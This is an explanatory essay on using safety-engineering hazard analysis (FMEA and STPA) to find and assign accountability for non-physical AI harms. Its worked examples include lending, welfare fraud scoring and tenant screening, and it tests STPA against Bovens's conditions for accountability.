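# Using Safety-Engineering Hazard Analysis to Hold AI Systems Accountable Outside Physical Safety

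## Hazard analysis, STPA and accountability explained

Hazard analysis is the practice of identifying how a system could cause harm, and how to prevent it, before anyone is harmed. Engineers developed it for weapons, aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, where waiting to learn from the first accident is too dangerous. Since about 2020, researchers have also tried it on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that cause other kinds of harm, such as wrongly denying a loan, stopping a benefit payment by mistake, serving one group of patients worse than another, or leaking private records. Researchers call these sociotechnical harms because they arise from a technology together with the people, rules and institutions around it. Even though these harms often involve no physical injury, people usually want to know who could have prevented them and who must answer for them.

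The two most important methods in this work are Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In FMEA, an analyst goes through a system part by part, or step by step, and lists how each could fail. In STPA, the analyst starts from the outcomes to avoid and looks for inadequate control, meaning ways people, organisations and software could let the system reach a dangerous state even though every part works as designed.

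### Where the methods came from

The US armed forces wrote down a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and by the early 1960s NASA contractors were using versions of it. Ford adopted the method in the 1970s, after the scandal over fuel-tank fires in its Pinto cars, and it has since spread to food processing, software and health care. Most of the other classical methods date from the 1960s, according to *An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial by the MIT engineers Leveson and Thomas. These include fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could produce it.

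The classical methods assume that accidents happen as a chain of events, in which one failure leads to the next until somebody gets hurt. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their later STPA handbook, illustrate this with a pressure tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and the fragments injure people nearby. On this model, an engineer can break the chain at any link, for example with a rust-proof lining or a shield, and can estimate the probability of an injury from the probabilities of the separate events.

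The estimate holds only if the parts behave in the assembled system as they do alone, if they affect each other in simple and direct ways, and if failures occur at random. These assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical machines of 1960. Software doesn't meet the last condition, because a program does not wear out and does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs. If its specification calls for something dangerous, the program will reliably do it.

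### How an FMEA works

An FMEA begins with a team, and course notes from Florida International University (FIU, 2012) recommend five to seven people, including outside suppliers. The team lists the ways a part or process step could fail. For each of these failure modes, it writes down at least one effect, one or more causes, and a way to prevent each cause. It then scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe the effect would be, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which it uses to decide what to fix first.

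Take the automatic doors of a metro train. A light curtain, which is a row of beams across the doorway, registers anyone standing in the way. One line of an FMEA for it might look like this, with scores invented for the purpose:

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain reports a clear doorway while a passenger stands in it | Doors close on the passenger | Faulty receiver circuit | Weekly test with a dummy object | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 |

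The detection score confuses people because a high number means that the failure is hard to detect. In O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, a failure that the team can always detect scores 1 and one that it can never detect scores 10. The worksheet in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* heads the column "Likelihood of Detection", which a newcomer could easily take to mean that 10 is good. Scoring a failure that nobody would ever notice as 1 instead of 10 reduces its RPN to a tenth of the correct value.

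Multiplying the scores can give misleading rankings. A minor nuisance that happens often and escapes notice could score 2 × 8 × 9 = 144, the same RPN as the injured passenger. The scores are also the team's own judgements, and O'Reilly's tables leave each team to define the levels. Quality Magazine reports that the car industry's newer FMEA handbook has replaced the RPN with an "action priority" matrix, in which the team looks up a priority for each combination of scores. Health-care teams have used the RPN in much the same way as engineers. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, an article on whether the method's results are valid, describes a multidisciplinary team that draws a flowchart of a high-risk process, finds the failures in it and calculates an RPN for each.

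### Accidents in which nothing fails

Harm that occurs while every part works does not fit easily in a table of failures. Leveson and Thomas collect such cases in their handbook, including one in which nobody was injured. A car rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked as its makers intended, but a car parked on a ferry also moves with its engine off, so the device disabled the cars and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

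The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander followed the same pattern at greater expense. Sensors on its landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements left it out. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

STPA is based on an accident model called the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and component failures are one cause among several. Safety is a property of the whole system, so one cannot tell whether a nuclear plant is safe by examining a single valve. Controls can be physical, such as an interlock that keeps a door shut, but they also include maintenance procedures, insurance conditions, regulations and the threat of a lawsuit.

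STAMP is a theory and doesn't give analysts a procedure to follow. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) describes the two methods for applying it, STPA, which looks for inadequate control in a system before a loss, and CAST, which looks for it after one. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison they know of. Because they developed and teach STPA, the claim needs independent support.

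### The four steps of STPA, on a train door

*An STPA Primer* works through part of an analysis of automatic train doors, which is small enough to follow from end to end.

The analysts begin with the purpose of the analysis. They list losses, meaning outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the doors, one will do to start with:

- L-1: A passenger or member of staff dies or suffers an injury.

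Next come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. The primer gives three:

- H-1: The doors shut on someone standing between them.
- H-2: The doors are open while the train is in motion or away from a station.
- H-3: People on board cannot get out in an emergency.

H-2 is a hazard even when the doors open on an empty moving carriage and injure nobody, because there could have been passengers aboard. A hazard must also lie inside the system boundary, which includes only what the analysts, or those they advise, can control. The state of the doors is inside this boundary, but rain on the rails is not. "Sensor failure" does not belong on the list of hazards either, because it is one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who lists it this early may overlook the other causes.

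Analysts derive a first safety constraint by restating a hazard as a requirement that would prevent it. For example, the doors must stay closed while the train is moving or away from a station. This constraint conflicts with H-3 if a fire stops the train in a tunnel, so the designers need an exception for evacuating a stationary train.

Someone has to choose which losses the analysis covers, and that choice affects every later step. Leveson and Thomas mention management, government regulations and customers as possible sources. In the primer's train door example, the analysts mark it as not hazardous if the doors stay shut while the train is at a platform, with nobody in the doorway and no emergency, because nobody gets hurt. A footnote adds that the answer would change if the analysis also covered inconvenience to passengers. Adding one loss to the list would therefore make the same door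 behaviour something to prevent.

In the second step, the analysts draw a control structure, which is a diagram of controllers, what they control, the control actions they send down and the feedback that comes back up. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The door controller can open the doors, stop opening them, close them or stop closing them. It selects among these actions using a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. Here the model consists of four facts: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether something blocks the doorway, and whether there is an emergency. Feedback from sensors keeps the model up to date, but the model can still be wrong, and many accidents start with such an error.

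The diagram can include people and organisations as well as machinery. One of Thomas's slides shows a rail system in which a control-centre operator sets routes and schedules and receives train positions and reports of anomalies. The primer extends this kind of diagram upwards through company management to regulators, who issue standards and receive incident reports. A higher position on the page means more authority. An arrow from regulator to company means that the regulator can give instructions, but the company may not follow them. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a manager who must make a decision without the necessary information, or a warning that goes to someone with no power to act on it.

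In the third step, the analysts look for circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action. The examples in this table concern the command to open the doors. The first three examples come from the primer, and the last assumes doors that move only while the command lasts.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example: "open doors" | Hazard |
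|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The train has stopped, there is an emergency, and the controller does not open the doors | H-3 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The controller opens the doors while the train is moving | H-2 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | In an emergency, the controller opens the doors too many seconds after the train stops | H-3 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The controller ends the command with the doors half open during an evacuation | H-3 |

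Each entry names the controller, the type, the action and the context, and links them to a hazard. The context matters most, because opening the doors is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. To avoid missing contexts, the primer combines the values of the process model. Four facts with two values each give 16 combinations, which the primer reduces to six rows for the case in which the doors do not open, since some facts make no difference once others are known. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but that guarantee covers only the types, so the table will still omit a person in the doorway if the analysts never thought of one.

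The exercise also reveals problems that the door controller cannot solve. If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, opening the doors may throw people onto the track, but keeping them shut traps people with the smoke. The primer's solution is to let passengers escape into the next carriage and have the braking system stop the train as soon as possible.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur and how it would lead to a loss. Some scenarios concern the controller, whose algorithm or process model may be flawed. Others concern what happens after the controller gives a correct command. For example, it may order the doors to open when the motor has no power.

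The primer's door controller relies on several sensors, including three speed sensors and platform sensors for each side of the train. Suppose that all three speed sensors measure how fast the wheels turn. A train brakes hard on wet rails as it enters a station, and its wheels lock and slide. The speed sensors correctly report zero because the wheels are not turning. A platform sensor reports that the train is alongside the platform, which is momentarily true. The controller's process model now shows a stationary train at a platform, so the controller opens the doors while the train is still sliding. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem in aircraft, where locked wheels give a reading of zero although the plane is still moving.

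An FMEA of the speed sensors would list a broken cable and a dead sensor, and a standard remedy for both is to fit three sensors instead of one. The extra sensors don't help when the wheels slide on wet rails, because all three can be working and still give the same wrong reading. A good FMEA team might well think of sliding wheels, but nothing in the worksheet prompts them to. STPA does prompt its users, by having them ask what could make the process model wrong. The scenario then leads to a specific design requirement that the controller must confirm the train has stopped by using a source that does not depend on the wheels.

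That requirement helps to enforce a safety constraint on the controller, and the analysts can trace the constraint back, link by link, to the loss it exists to prevent:

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety constraint | The door controller must not open the doors while the train is moving |
| Unsafe control action it prevents | The door controller opens the doors while the train is moving |
| Hazard | H-2: The doors are open while the train is in motion or away from a station |
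| Loss | L-1: A passenger or member of staff dies or suffers an injury |

An STPA produces no number like the 144 in the FMEA. It leaves out probabilities on purpose because, according to the primer, nobody has reliable figures for design flaws or human decisions, and a made-up number encourages complacency. As a result, STPA gives a manager with a fixed budget less help in choosing what to fix first. The stakeholders can rank the losses, and each finding then takes its rank from the losses it traces to, but this ranking doesn't measure how likely the losses are.

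### What accountability means

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) traces accountability to 1085, when William I of England required landholders to render a count of what they possessed. People now use the word for almost anything they admire in an institution, so Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, proposed a definition narrow enough for researchers to check whether accountability exists in a given case. His definition, now standard, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

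For example, suppose the doors open while the train is sliding and a passenger falls out. The actor might be the company that runs the trains, the manufacturer of the doors or an individual engineer. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a court, an accident inspectorate, a parliamentary committee, a professional tribunal or perhaps a passengers' association. The actor must tell the forum what it did and give its reasons. A press release would not count, because it is not addressed to a particular forum and gives nobody the chance to question the actor.

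The forum then judges the conduct, which requires a standard. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the same scheme, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says that accountability includes formulating and applying norms for assessing both the conduct and the reasons given for it. Standards differ between forums. A court applies statutes and precedent, while a professional tribunal applies the profession's code, so an engineer could meet one standard and fail the other.

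Consequences may be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, but they need not actually be imposed. They can also come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone, yet they often secure redress because parliament or a minister can act on what they find.

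Responsibility, liability and transparency are easily confused with accountability and with one another. Responsibility here means a duty. For example, the maintenance manager is responsible for testing the doors, whether or not anyone checks. Many languages, including French, German and Dutch, have no separate word for accountability, which may partly explain the confusion. Liability is a legal obligation to pay or to suffer a penalty. It can follow from being held to account, but an insurer can also settle a claim without anyone explaining what happened. Transparency means that information is open to view. Bovens treats it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since a company may publish all its door-test records even if no one has the standing to question them.

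Large organisations are harder to hold accountable because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision, and so many have moved on by the time it goes wrong, that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, start with whoever is at the top, hold every member answerable for the whole, or try to judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds individual judgement the fairest, but it requires the most knowledge of the organisation's inner workings.

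An STPA control structure records some of that knowledge: who can act on what, with which information and under whose authority. Each constraint in the analysis traces back to a loss that somebody declared unacceptable. But analysts do this work in advance, usually for the organisation that builds or runs the system, whereas a forum mostly examines conduct after the fact, on behalf of other people. The four steps don't require anyone to show the analysis to a court, a regulator or the person who was refused the loan. The question is whether STPA and related methods can serve as a general framework for holding people and organisations accountable for AI systems when the harm is not physical, and what someone would have to add to them first.

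## The argument that STPA can cover any kind of harm

Much of the case for taking STPA out of cockpits and into benefits offices comes from Roel Dobbe, who studies automation in public services at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, took seven lessons that Nancy Leveson had drawn from accidents with software-controlled machinery and applied them to AI in policing, welfare and driving. The chapter contains no numbered argument, but its reasoning, together with that of related work, comes down to this:

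Premise 1: A loss is whatever stakeholders find unacceptable, so it need not be physical.

Premise 2: AI harms arise from interactions in a whole system, and not only from a faulty model.

Premise 3: Analysts can model the people and institutions in that system as controllers.

Premise 4: Constraints derived from unsafe control actions reduce the losses.

Conclusion: STPA can find and reduce any kind of harm from AI, including the kinds that injure nobody.

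Each premise is easy to accept in a weak form. The conclusion needs stronger forms, mainly because of the word "any".

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. One loss is that a person who would have repaid goes without a loan. The matching hazard is that the lender has refused a creditworthy applicant. An unsafe control action would be a loan officer confirming the model's refusal when the applicant's file contains an error, so the constraint is that the officer must check the file before confirming. The analysis has the same form as the one for the train doors, although nobody can be physically hurt.

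### What counts as a loss

STPA defines a loss broadly enough to include any kind of harm. Leveson and Thomas's examples include death, pollution, a damaged reputation and leaked personal information. To find the losses, analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and restate each value as a loss. The later steps are the same whether the value is survival or privacy. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* that a loss can also occur outside the system boundary. If a lender refuses an applicant who then turns to a loan shark, the harm occurs outside the lender's system, but the lender controlled the refusal that led to it.

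So premise 1 is nearly true by definition, and analysts have applied it without difficulty. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. It lists six losses, including losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility, and none involves an injury.

The objection is that people agree plane crashes are unacceptable but disagree about what is fair. Rismani and colleagues concede that harms from AI are contested and depend on context, and that there is no single agreed notion of what is acceptable.

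This disagreement causes trouble as soon as the analysts try to write down a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against hazards such as "the aircraft experiences an unsafe state", because this wording uses the term it should define. "The lender decides unfairly" has the same defect. The analysts must say which state of affairs is unfair, and the candidates conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 80 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. It refuses no creditworthy applicant, but it approves group B less often than group A. To equalise the rates, it must refuse 20 people in group A who would have repaid, lend to 20 people in group B who will default, or do some of each. Refusing good applicants, lending to people who cannot repay, and approving the groups at different rates are all plausible hazards, and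 the lender cannot avoid all three.

The constraints on the train doors also conflicted, but the designers could write an exception for a stationary train in an emergency. No redesign can resolve the conflict here, because it comes from the numbers of applicants who would repay. Somebody therefore has to decide which loss matters most. Leveson and Thomas do not say whose ranking of the losses counts when stakeholders disagree.

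Rismani and colleagues accept that no procedure can force an analyst to list every harm, but they reply that if analysts must list the losses first, an omission becomes visible and open to challenge. A team that only tests a model for accuracy never has to state that it ignored privacy. Leveson and Thomas go a little further and tell analysts to document any losses they deliberately exclude.

This reply is good but limited, because an omission is visible only to someone who can read the list. If the lender keeps the analysis private, an applicant can't object to what it leaves out. The objection also has to come from someone with enough standing to make the analysts add the loss. Premise 1 therefore holds only in the sense that analysts may enter any loss and the later steps of the analysis will work on it. Other people have to choose the losses and settle disputes about them.

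### Harm from interactions and harm from purpose

For premise 2, Dobbe's main example of harm without physical injury is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until its forecasts pass a statistical test for bias. Officers then use the forecasts at their own discretion and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The police retrain the model on data from these arrests, which brings the bias back, and no test of the model alone would have caught this. Dobbe proposes drawing the system boundary to include where the data originate and where officers use the tool.

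Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2025) observes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that an accurate facial recognition system works well for an official who wants to single out a minority. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong without making flying dangerous, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

An earlier paper, Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024, first presented at a workshop in 2020), compares three technical problems from a well-known list with real failures. One was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Newspapers focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and on the test driver, who was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that Uber's managers had a way to review drivers' behavior but rarely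 used it. Raji and Dobbe give the company's poor safety culture as the official cause. The investigators made a more moderate claim, which Dobbe quotes in the 2022 chapter, that the poor safety culture was the source of several contributing factors.

In their case from medicine, which involved no crash, a cancer centre at the University of Texas spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson, a system meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The drug approval, the privacy law and the learning method were each reasonable, but together they produced a tool that no doctor trusted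 enough to use on a patient.

This evidence shows that some harms arise from interactions, but not how many, since Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to make a point, and their most detailed ones are fatal car crashes. Jatho and colleagues go further, stating that social and ethical harms emerge at the system level, so engineers must deal with them there. That is plausible for predictive policing but too strong as a general rule, because sometimes the harm comes from a bad model. STPA can handle that case too, because a faulty component is one cause analysts look for in the fourth step.

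Harm that lies in a system's purpose is a harder case. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) argue that an FMEA or an STPA could make software that classifies people by gender only marginally safer, and could not address the concern that nobody should automate that task. More generally, they write, neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society.

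Part of the reason is Leveson and Thomas's rule that a hazard must be a state to prevent, not a state that the system has to be in to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard, because aircraft are built to fly. The gender classifier's critics want to prevent the state "the software has assigned a gender to someone without asking", but assigning genders is the software's purpose. An analyst who follows the rule will therefore strike that state off the list of hazards and look for others, such as wrong classifications or leaked photographs.

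The analyst could insist on keeping the hazard. Inverting it then gives the constraint that the software must not assign a gender to anyone without asking, and meeting that constraint would mean scrapping the software. The four steps include no rule for choosing between accepting the constraint and dropping the hazard, so the decision will fall to whoever commissioned the work, who probably wants the software.

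Dobbe is more hopeful, and suggests that system safety could help people understand when using an AI system is a good idea in the first place. Analysts who find a serious loss but can't write an enforceable constraint to prevent it do have a reason not to build the system. But finding no such loss doesn't show that the system ought to exist, because the analysts took its purpose as given. Unless they compare the system's goal with the losses, they can also miss that it has the wrong goal, as when a risk score predicts something other than the harm it is meant to prevent.

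Premise 2 holds if it is narrowed to "many AI harms". Harms that come from a system's purpose need a separate decision, preferably before anyone starts the hazard analysis.

### People and institutions as controllers

Leveson and Thomas count culture and individual self-interest as controls, along with regulations and lawsuits. On this view, the Uber case fits STPA easily. The managers were controllers responsible for the driver's behaviour, and warning a distracted driver was a control action. They did not give the warning when the driver needed it, which is one of the four types of unsafe control action.

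An STPA control structure can also include public bodies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies welfare software in a Dutch city and presents a control structure that includes caseworkers, the city's aldermen, its council and the national parliament.

Dobbe lists four things that any controller needs, whether it is a person, an office or a program: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. He applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and some families lost their homes. According to Dobbe, officials acted on a risk classification that used illegitimate inputs, lacked safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation does to a household. If the model of the process had included the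 families' finances and health, the designers could have written constraints to protect them, including proper ways to contest a verdict. This is hindsight, and Dobbe does not report an analysis of the scandal, but the example shows that analysts can ask the same questions about a tax office as about a door controller.

The objection to premise 3 comes from people who use the method. *From Silos to Systems*, by Rismani and colleagues, lists as a known limitation that STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback, and so misses collaborative decisions and social influence. For example, two loan officers might talk over a difficult application and decide to refuse it, without either instructing the other. An analyst can draw an arrow in each direction, but then the diagram shows each officer controlling the other and no longer shows who could have stopped the refusal. Similarly,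 everybody at a branch might know that the manager dislikes staff overruling the model, though the manager has never said so. This influences staff, but there is no command for the analyst to classify as missing, wrong, late or too long.

Groups without formal power are just as hard to place. Civil society organisations in the Dutch study had no authority over the city and worked by publishing research and persuading politicians and ombudsmen. An analyst can easily leave such work out of a diagram of who commands whom. Staff from the ombudsman's office objected that the map described systems, while their own work began with the human interest.

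The diagrams can themselves cause harm. Dobbe warns that system safety methods will always "redraw, solidify, and impose power relationships". A benefit claimant or loan applicant usually appears at the bottom of the diagram, as part of the process that others control. Dobbe proposes making these power relationships explicit and having vulnerable people take part when analysts draw up the structure. De Troya and colleagues likewise treat deciding what to put on a map as a political choice.

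These points narrow premise 3 but do not refute it. A control structure is a reasonable model of authority, meaning who may instruct, inspect or stop whom. Where people act through persuasion, habit or shared judgement, analysts need another source of information, such as interviews, and should not assume that nothing is happening where the diagram is blank.

### Who enforces a constraint

Engineers can often build a constraint into an aircraft, but a constraint on a loan officer is only a written rule until someone enforces it. Premise 4 therefore requires a person or body with both the power and the motive to enforce the constraints, and STPA doesn't supply one.

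Uber had the power to check on its drivers through their managers, but it lacked a sufficient motive. An STPA before the crash might well have produced the constraint that managers must monitor the drivers, and the company would have replied, truthfully, that it already had a procedure for that.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate motive with a case that involves no physical danger. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers brought a class action because the release exposed private information. The release benefited the company and harmed its customers, so better foresight alone would not have stopped it. The customers had a legal case because video records are among the most strongly protected personal records in the United States, and Netflix cancelled a contest after the suit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been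 as willing to compromise without that legal duty. They contrast the case with screen addiction, where platforms face less legal risk and have hardly changed their decisions.

Constraints can weaken over time even when they are enforced. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that systems drift towards higher risk in a predictable way, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to help organisations notice the drift. Serious drift can occur even in aviation, an industry known for its safety culture. Under pressure from competitors, Boeing bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automated controls, and two of the aircraft crashed.

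Non-physical harm may go unnoticed. The lender, for example, discovers that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but it doesn't discover that it refused a good applicant, because that applicant never gets the chance to repay. In Dobbe's terms, the lender cannot observe the state it is supposed to control. It also has little reason to look, since the loss falls mostly on someone else. Leveson and Thomas allow for constraints on what must happen after a hazard has occurred, so the analysts could require the lender to re-examine a sample of refusals and reverse the wrong ones. That would supply the missing feedback, but it would also cost money that the lender has little reason to spend.

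A defender of STPA can answer that the method already covers all this. If managers fail to enforce a constraint, their failure is an unsafe control action, and the analysts can add a regulator above the managers to correct it. If the regulator does nothing, they can add a minister above the regulator. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but every control structure still has somebody at the top whom nobody else in the diagram can compel.

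Dobbe writes in a 2025 paper that people have used system safety methods to promote fairness, justice, privacy and access, but names no case in which the methods measurably reduced harm of that kind. The successes Dobbe cites are in fields such as aviation and medical devices. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues note that in medical devices and cars, the adoption of safety engineering came with changes in regulation and in the companies, which makes it hard to credit the analysis alone. The defensible version of premise 4 is that a constraint reduces a loss if someone can tell when it has been broken and has the authority and a reason to act.

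### Models with no single use

All four premises assume that there is a particular system to analyse. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can draft both loan refusals and poems. Its developer cannot list the stakeholders, because almost anyone might be one, and cannot draw the control structure for a use that does not exist yet.

In a February 2025 reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field by 96 experts, Dobbe concludes from this that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The survey's glossary described safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and described a system as one or more models plus components such as filters and interfaces, with no people in it. Dobbe objects that a model cannot be safe in isolation, since safety depends on where and how people use it. The reply also invokes what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel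 limits what an engineer can build, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should or must not do. Dobbe suggests that in many safety-critical settings people should build simpler models instead of general-purpose ones.

The argument shows only that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, which is a weaker claim than the slogan. Some uses may still be safe, and Dobbe's own work with Rismani and Moon suggests a way to proceed. When they analysed text-to-image generators, they found that a system boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. So they drew the boundary around making and publishing one output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people choose the prompts, set the safety filters and decide whether to publish, and constraints can govern each of these decisions.

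A drawback of the solution is that it divides control between parties who may never meet. Suppose the lender's officers start using a chatbot to summarise applicants' files. The lender can analyse that use and require officers to read the original file before they refuse anyone, but it cannot control how the developer trained the model or how the next update will change the summaries. The developer can control both, but may not know that the lender's applicants exist. Neither party can complete the analysis unless a contract or a law connects them.

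The lender also cannot simply pass its results on to the next user of the same chatbot. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues caution that the findings of an FMEA or an STPA do not always hold in a different context, and they leave the use of these methods on general-purpose systems as an open problem. A hospital using the same model to summarise patient records would have to start again with its own list of losses.

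## Whether tracing control amounts to accountability

In a hypothetical case, a landlord uses a tenant-screening tool. A data supplier copies eviction judgments from court records and sells them to a software vendor, whose program matches the judgments to applicants and recommends "accept" or "decline". When a woman applies for a flat, the program wrongly matches her to the eviction of another woman with the same name, and the landlord turns her down.

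An STPA before launch might well have found this path to harm. The loss is that a suitable tenant goes without a home, and the hazard is that the landlord has refused a suitable applicant. The supplier could have prevented the harm by including dates of birth, the vendor by refusing to match on a name alone, and the landlord by asking the woman about the eviction before deciding.

The analysts would then know who controlled what, but Bovens warns against equating control with accountability. Control means having power over what someone does, and accountability is only one form of it. Orders, financial incentives and laws are other forms, and none of them by itself makes anyone explain their conduct. The woman could have three well-documented controllers above her, none of whom owes her an explanation.

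### STPA against Bovens's seven conditions

Bovens breaks his definition of accountability into seven conditions. An STPA of the screening tool would meet some of them partly and others not at all:

| Condition | What the STPA offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An actor stands in a relation to a forum | The actors: supplier, vendor and landlord | The forum |
| The actor has an obligation to come forward | Nothing | A law, contract or professional rule |
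| The actor explains and justifies | The reason for each safety constraint | The reasons for what the actor really did |
| The account concerns the actor's conduct | What each controller ought to do | A record of what each one did |
| The forum can ask questions | A good list of things to ask | The right to ask, and access to the answers |
| The forum can pass judgement | Constraints that could serve as standards | A forum that accepts them |
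| The actor may face consequences | Nothing | A fine, an order, a lost contract or bad publicity |

The analysis is best at supplying standards and the reasons for them. A court could apply the rule "The vendor must not match an eviction to an applicant on name alone," and the trace back to the loss explains why the rule exists. But if the vendor shipped name-only matching anyway, a court will want to know who decided that and why, and an analysis finished a year earlier doesn't contain the answer. CAST, the STAMP method for studying a loss afterwards, comes closer because its users reconstruct what went wrong with each control, but it doesn't give the woman a right to read the result.

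Analysts of a welfare tool have listed the inability to contest a refusal as a loss. Analysts can derive a requirement for an appeal body from such a loss, but someone outside the analysis still has to set up that body.

A forum may not be enough either. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that regulators who rely on companies' good faith gradually adopt the companies' priorities, so the forum must also answer to the public, mostly through the courts. This is difficult in the US, where courts look for an injury to a particular person. Robert Williams could sue over the Detroit police's use of facial recognition because the police had wrongly arrested him, but he could not have sued merely because he belonged to a group that the software recognised badly. If name matching goes wrong more often for people with common surnames, they share a grievance,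 but most of them will never learn which refusals these errors caused.

Metcalf and colleagues insist that accountability is a relation between people and not a property of a system. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (2026), an article by Cockburn, a manager at the company Synoptix, contradicts them less than its title suggests. Cockburn argues that nobody can assign accountability unless the system has clear decision rights, evidence that others can audit, and control points that work under stress. An STPA can help designers provide all of these, and a tribunal would struggle without them.

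### From "could have prevented it" to "must answer for it"

Being able to prevent the refusal does not make someone accountable for it, so the control structure is not a list of culprits. The woman could have prevented the refusal too, by attaching a letter saying she had never been evicted. Nobody would hold her answerable for leaving the letter out, because she had no duty to clear herself of a stranger's eviction.

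So showing that someone had control establishes accountability only if they also had a duty. A safety constraint resembles a duty, but the analysts wrote it, perhaps on the vendor's behalf, and the data supplier may never have seen it. It binds the supplier only if a contract, a law or a professional code imposes it.

Accountability also depends on what each controller knew. Suppose the vendor knew from its own tests that matching by name often attached the wrong record, while the landlord saw only the word "decline" and didn't know of the danger. The landlord's ignorance is a weaker excuse if several applicants have already complained of mistaken identity, because always excusing ignorance would give everyone a reason to avoid finding out. The feedback arrows in a control structure help by showing what information each controller should have received, but they don't show whether it arrived.

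Finally, the controller must have had a real capacity to act. The landlord's letting agent is allowed to overrule the program, but that power is nominal if the agent has two minutes per application and can't see the record behind the recommendation. Cockburn's test is whether the human could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". If not, Cockburn warns, the person at the end of the process becomes liable by default without having real control. If the courts publish judgments without dates of birth, the supplier might also claim that it couldn't act, but it could still have declined to sell such records for tenant screening.

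On these facts the vendor deserves most of the blame, and the landlord should perhaps explain why it bought a tool that its staff could not check. One party's failure to act does not cancel another's duty, so none of the three is excused because the other two could also have stopped the refusal.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "answerable", which can mean either having to answer questions or deserving blame. Control is nearly enough reason to question someone. A tribunal looking into the refusal would be right to call all three businesses, because it can't otherwise find out what happened. Blame requires more than control. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame as causing harm through faulty action, and an STPA provides much more information about possible causes than about fault.

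### Many hands, and errors that nobody owns

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, in 1996 described four barriers to accountability in computerised societies. One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens describes in government offices. Machine learning makes it worse because different groups may frame the task, collect the data, train the model, choose a version and monitor it in use, often starting from a model that another company trained. The vendor's matching program might contain components from companies that know nothing about tenant screening.

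STPA is useful against this barrier because analysts who draw the control structure during design record who is responsible for what before people change jobs. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harms through pre-trained components a tractable technical challenge, and they recommend audits at each stage of development instead of one at the end.

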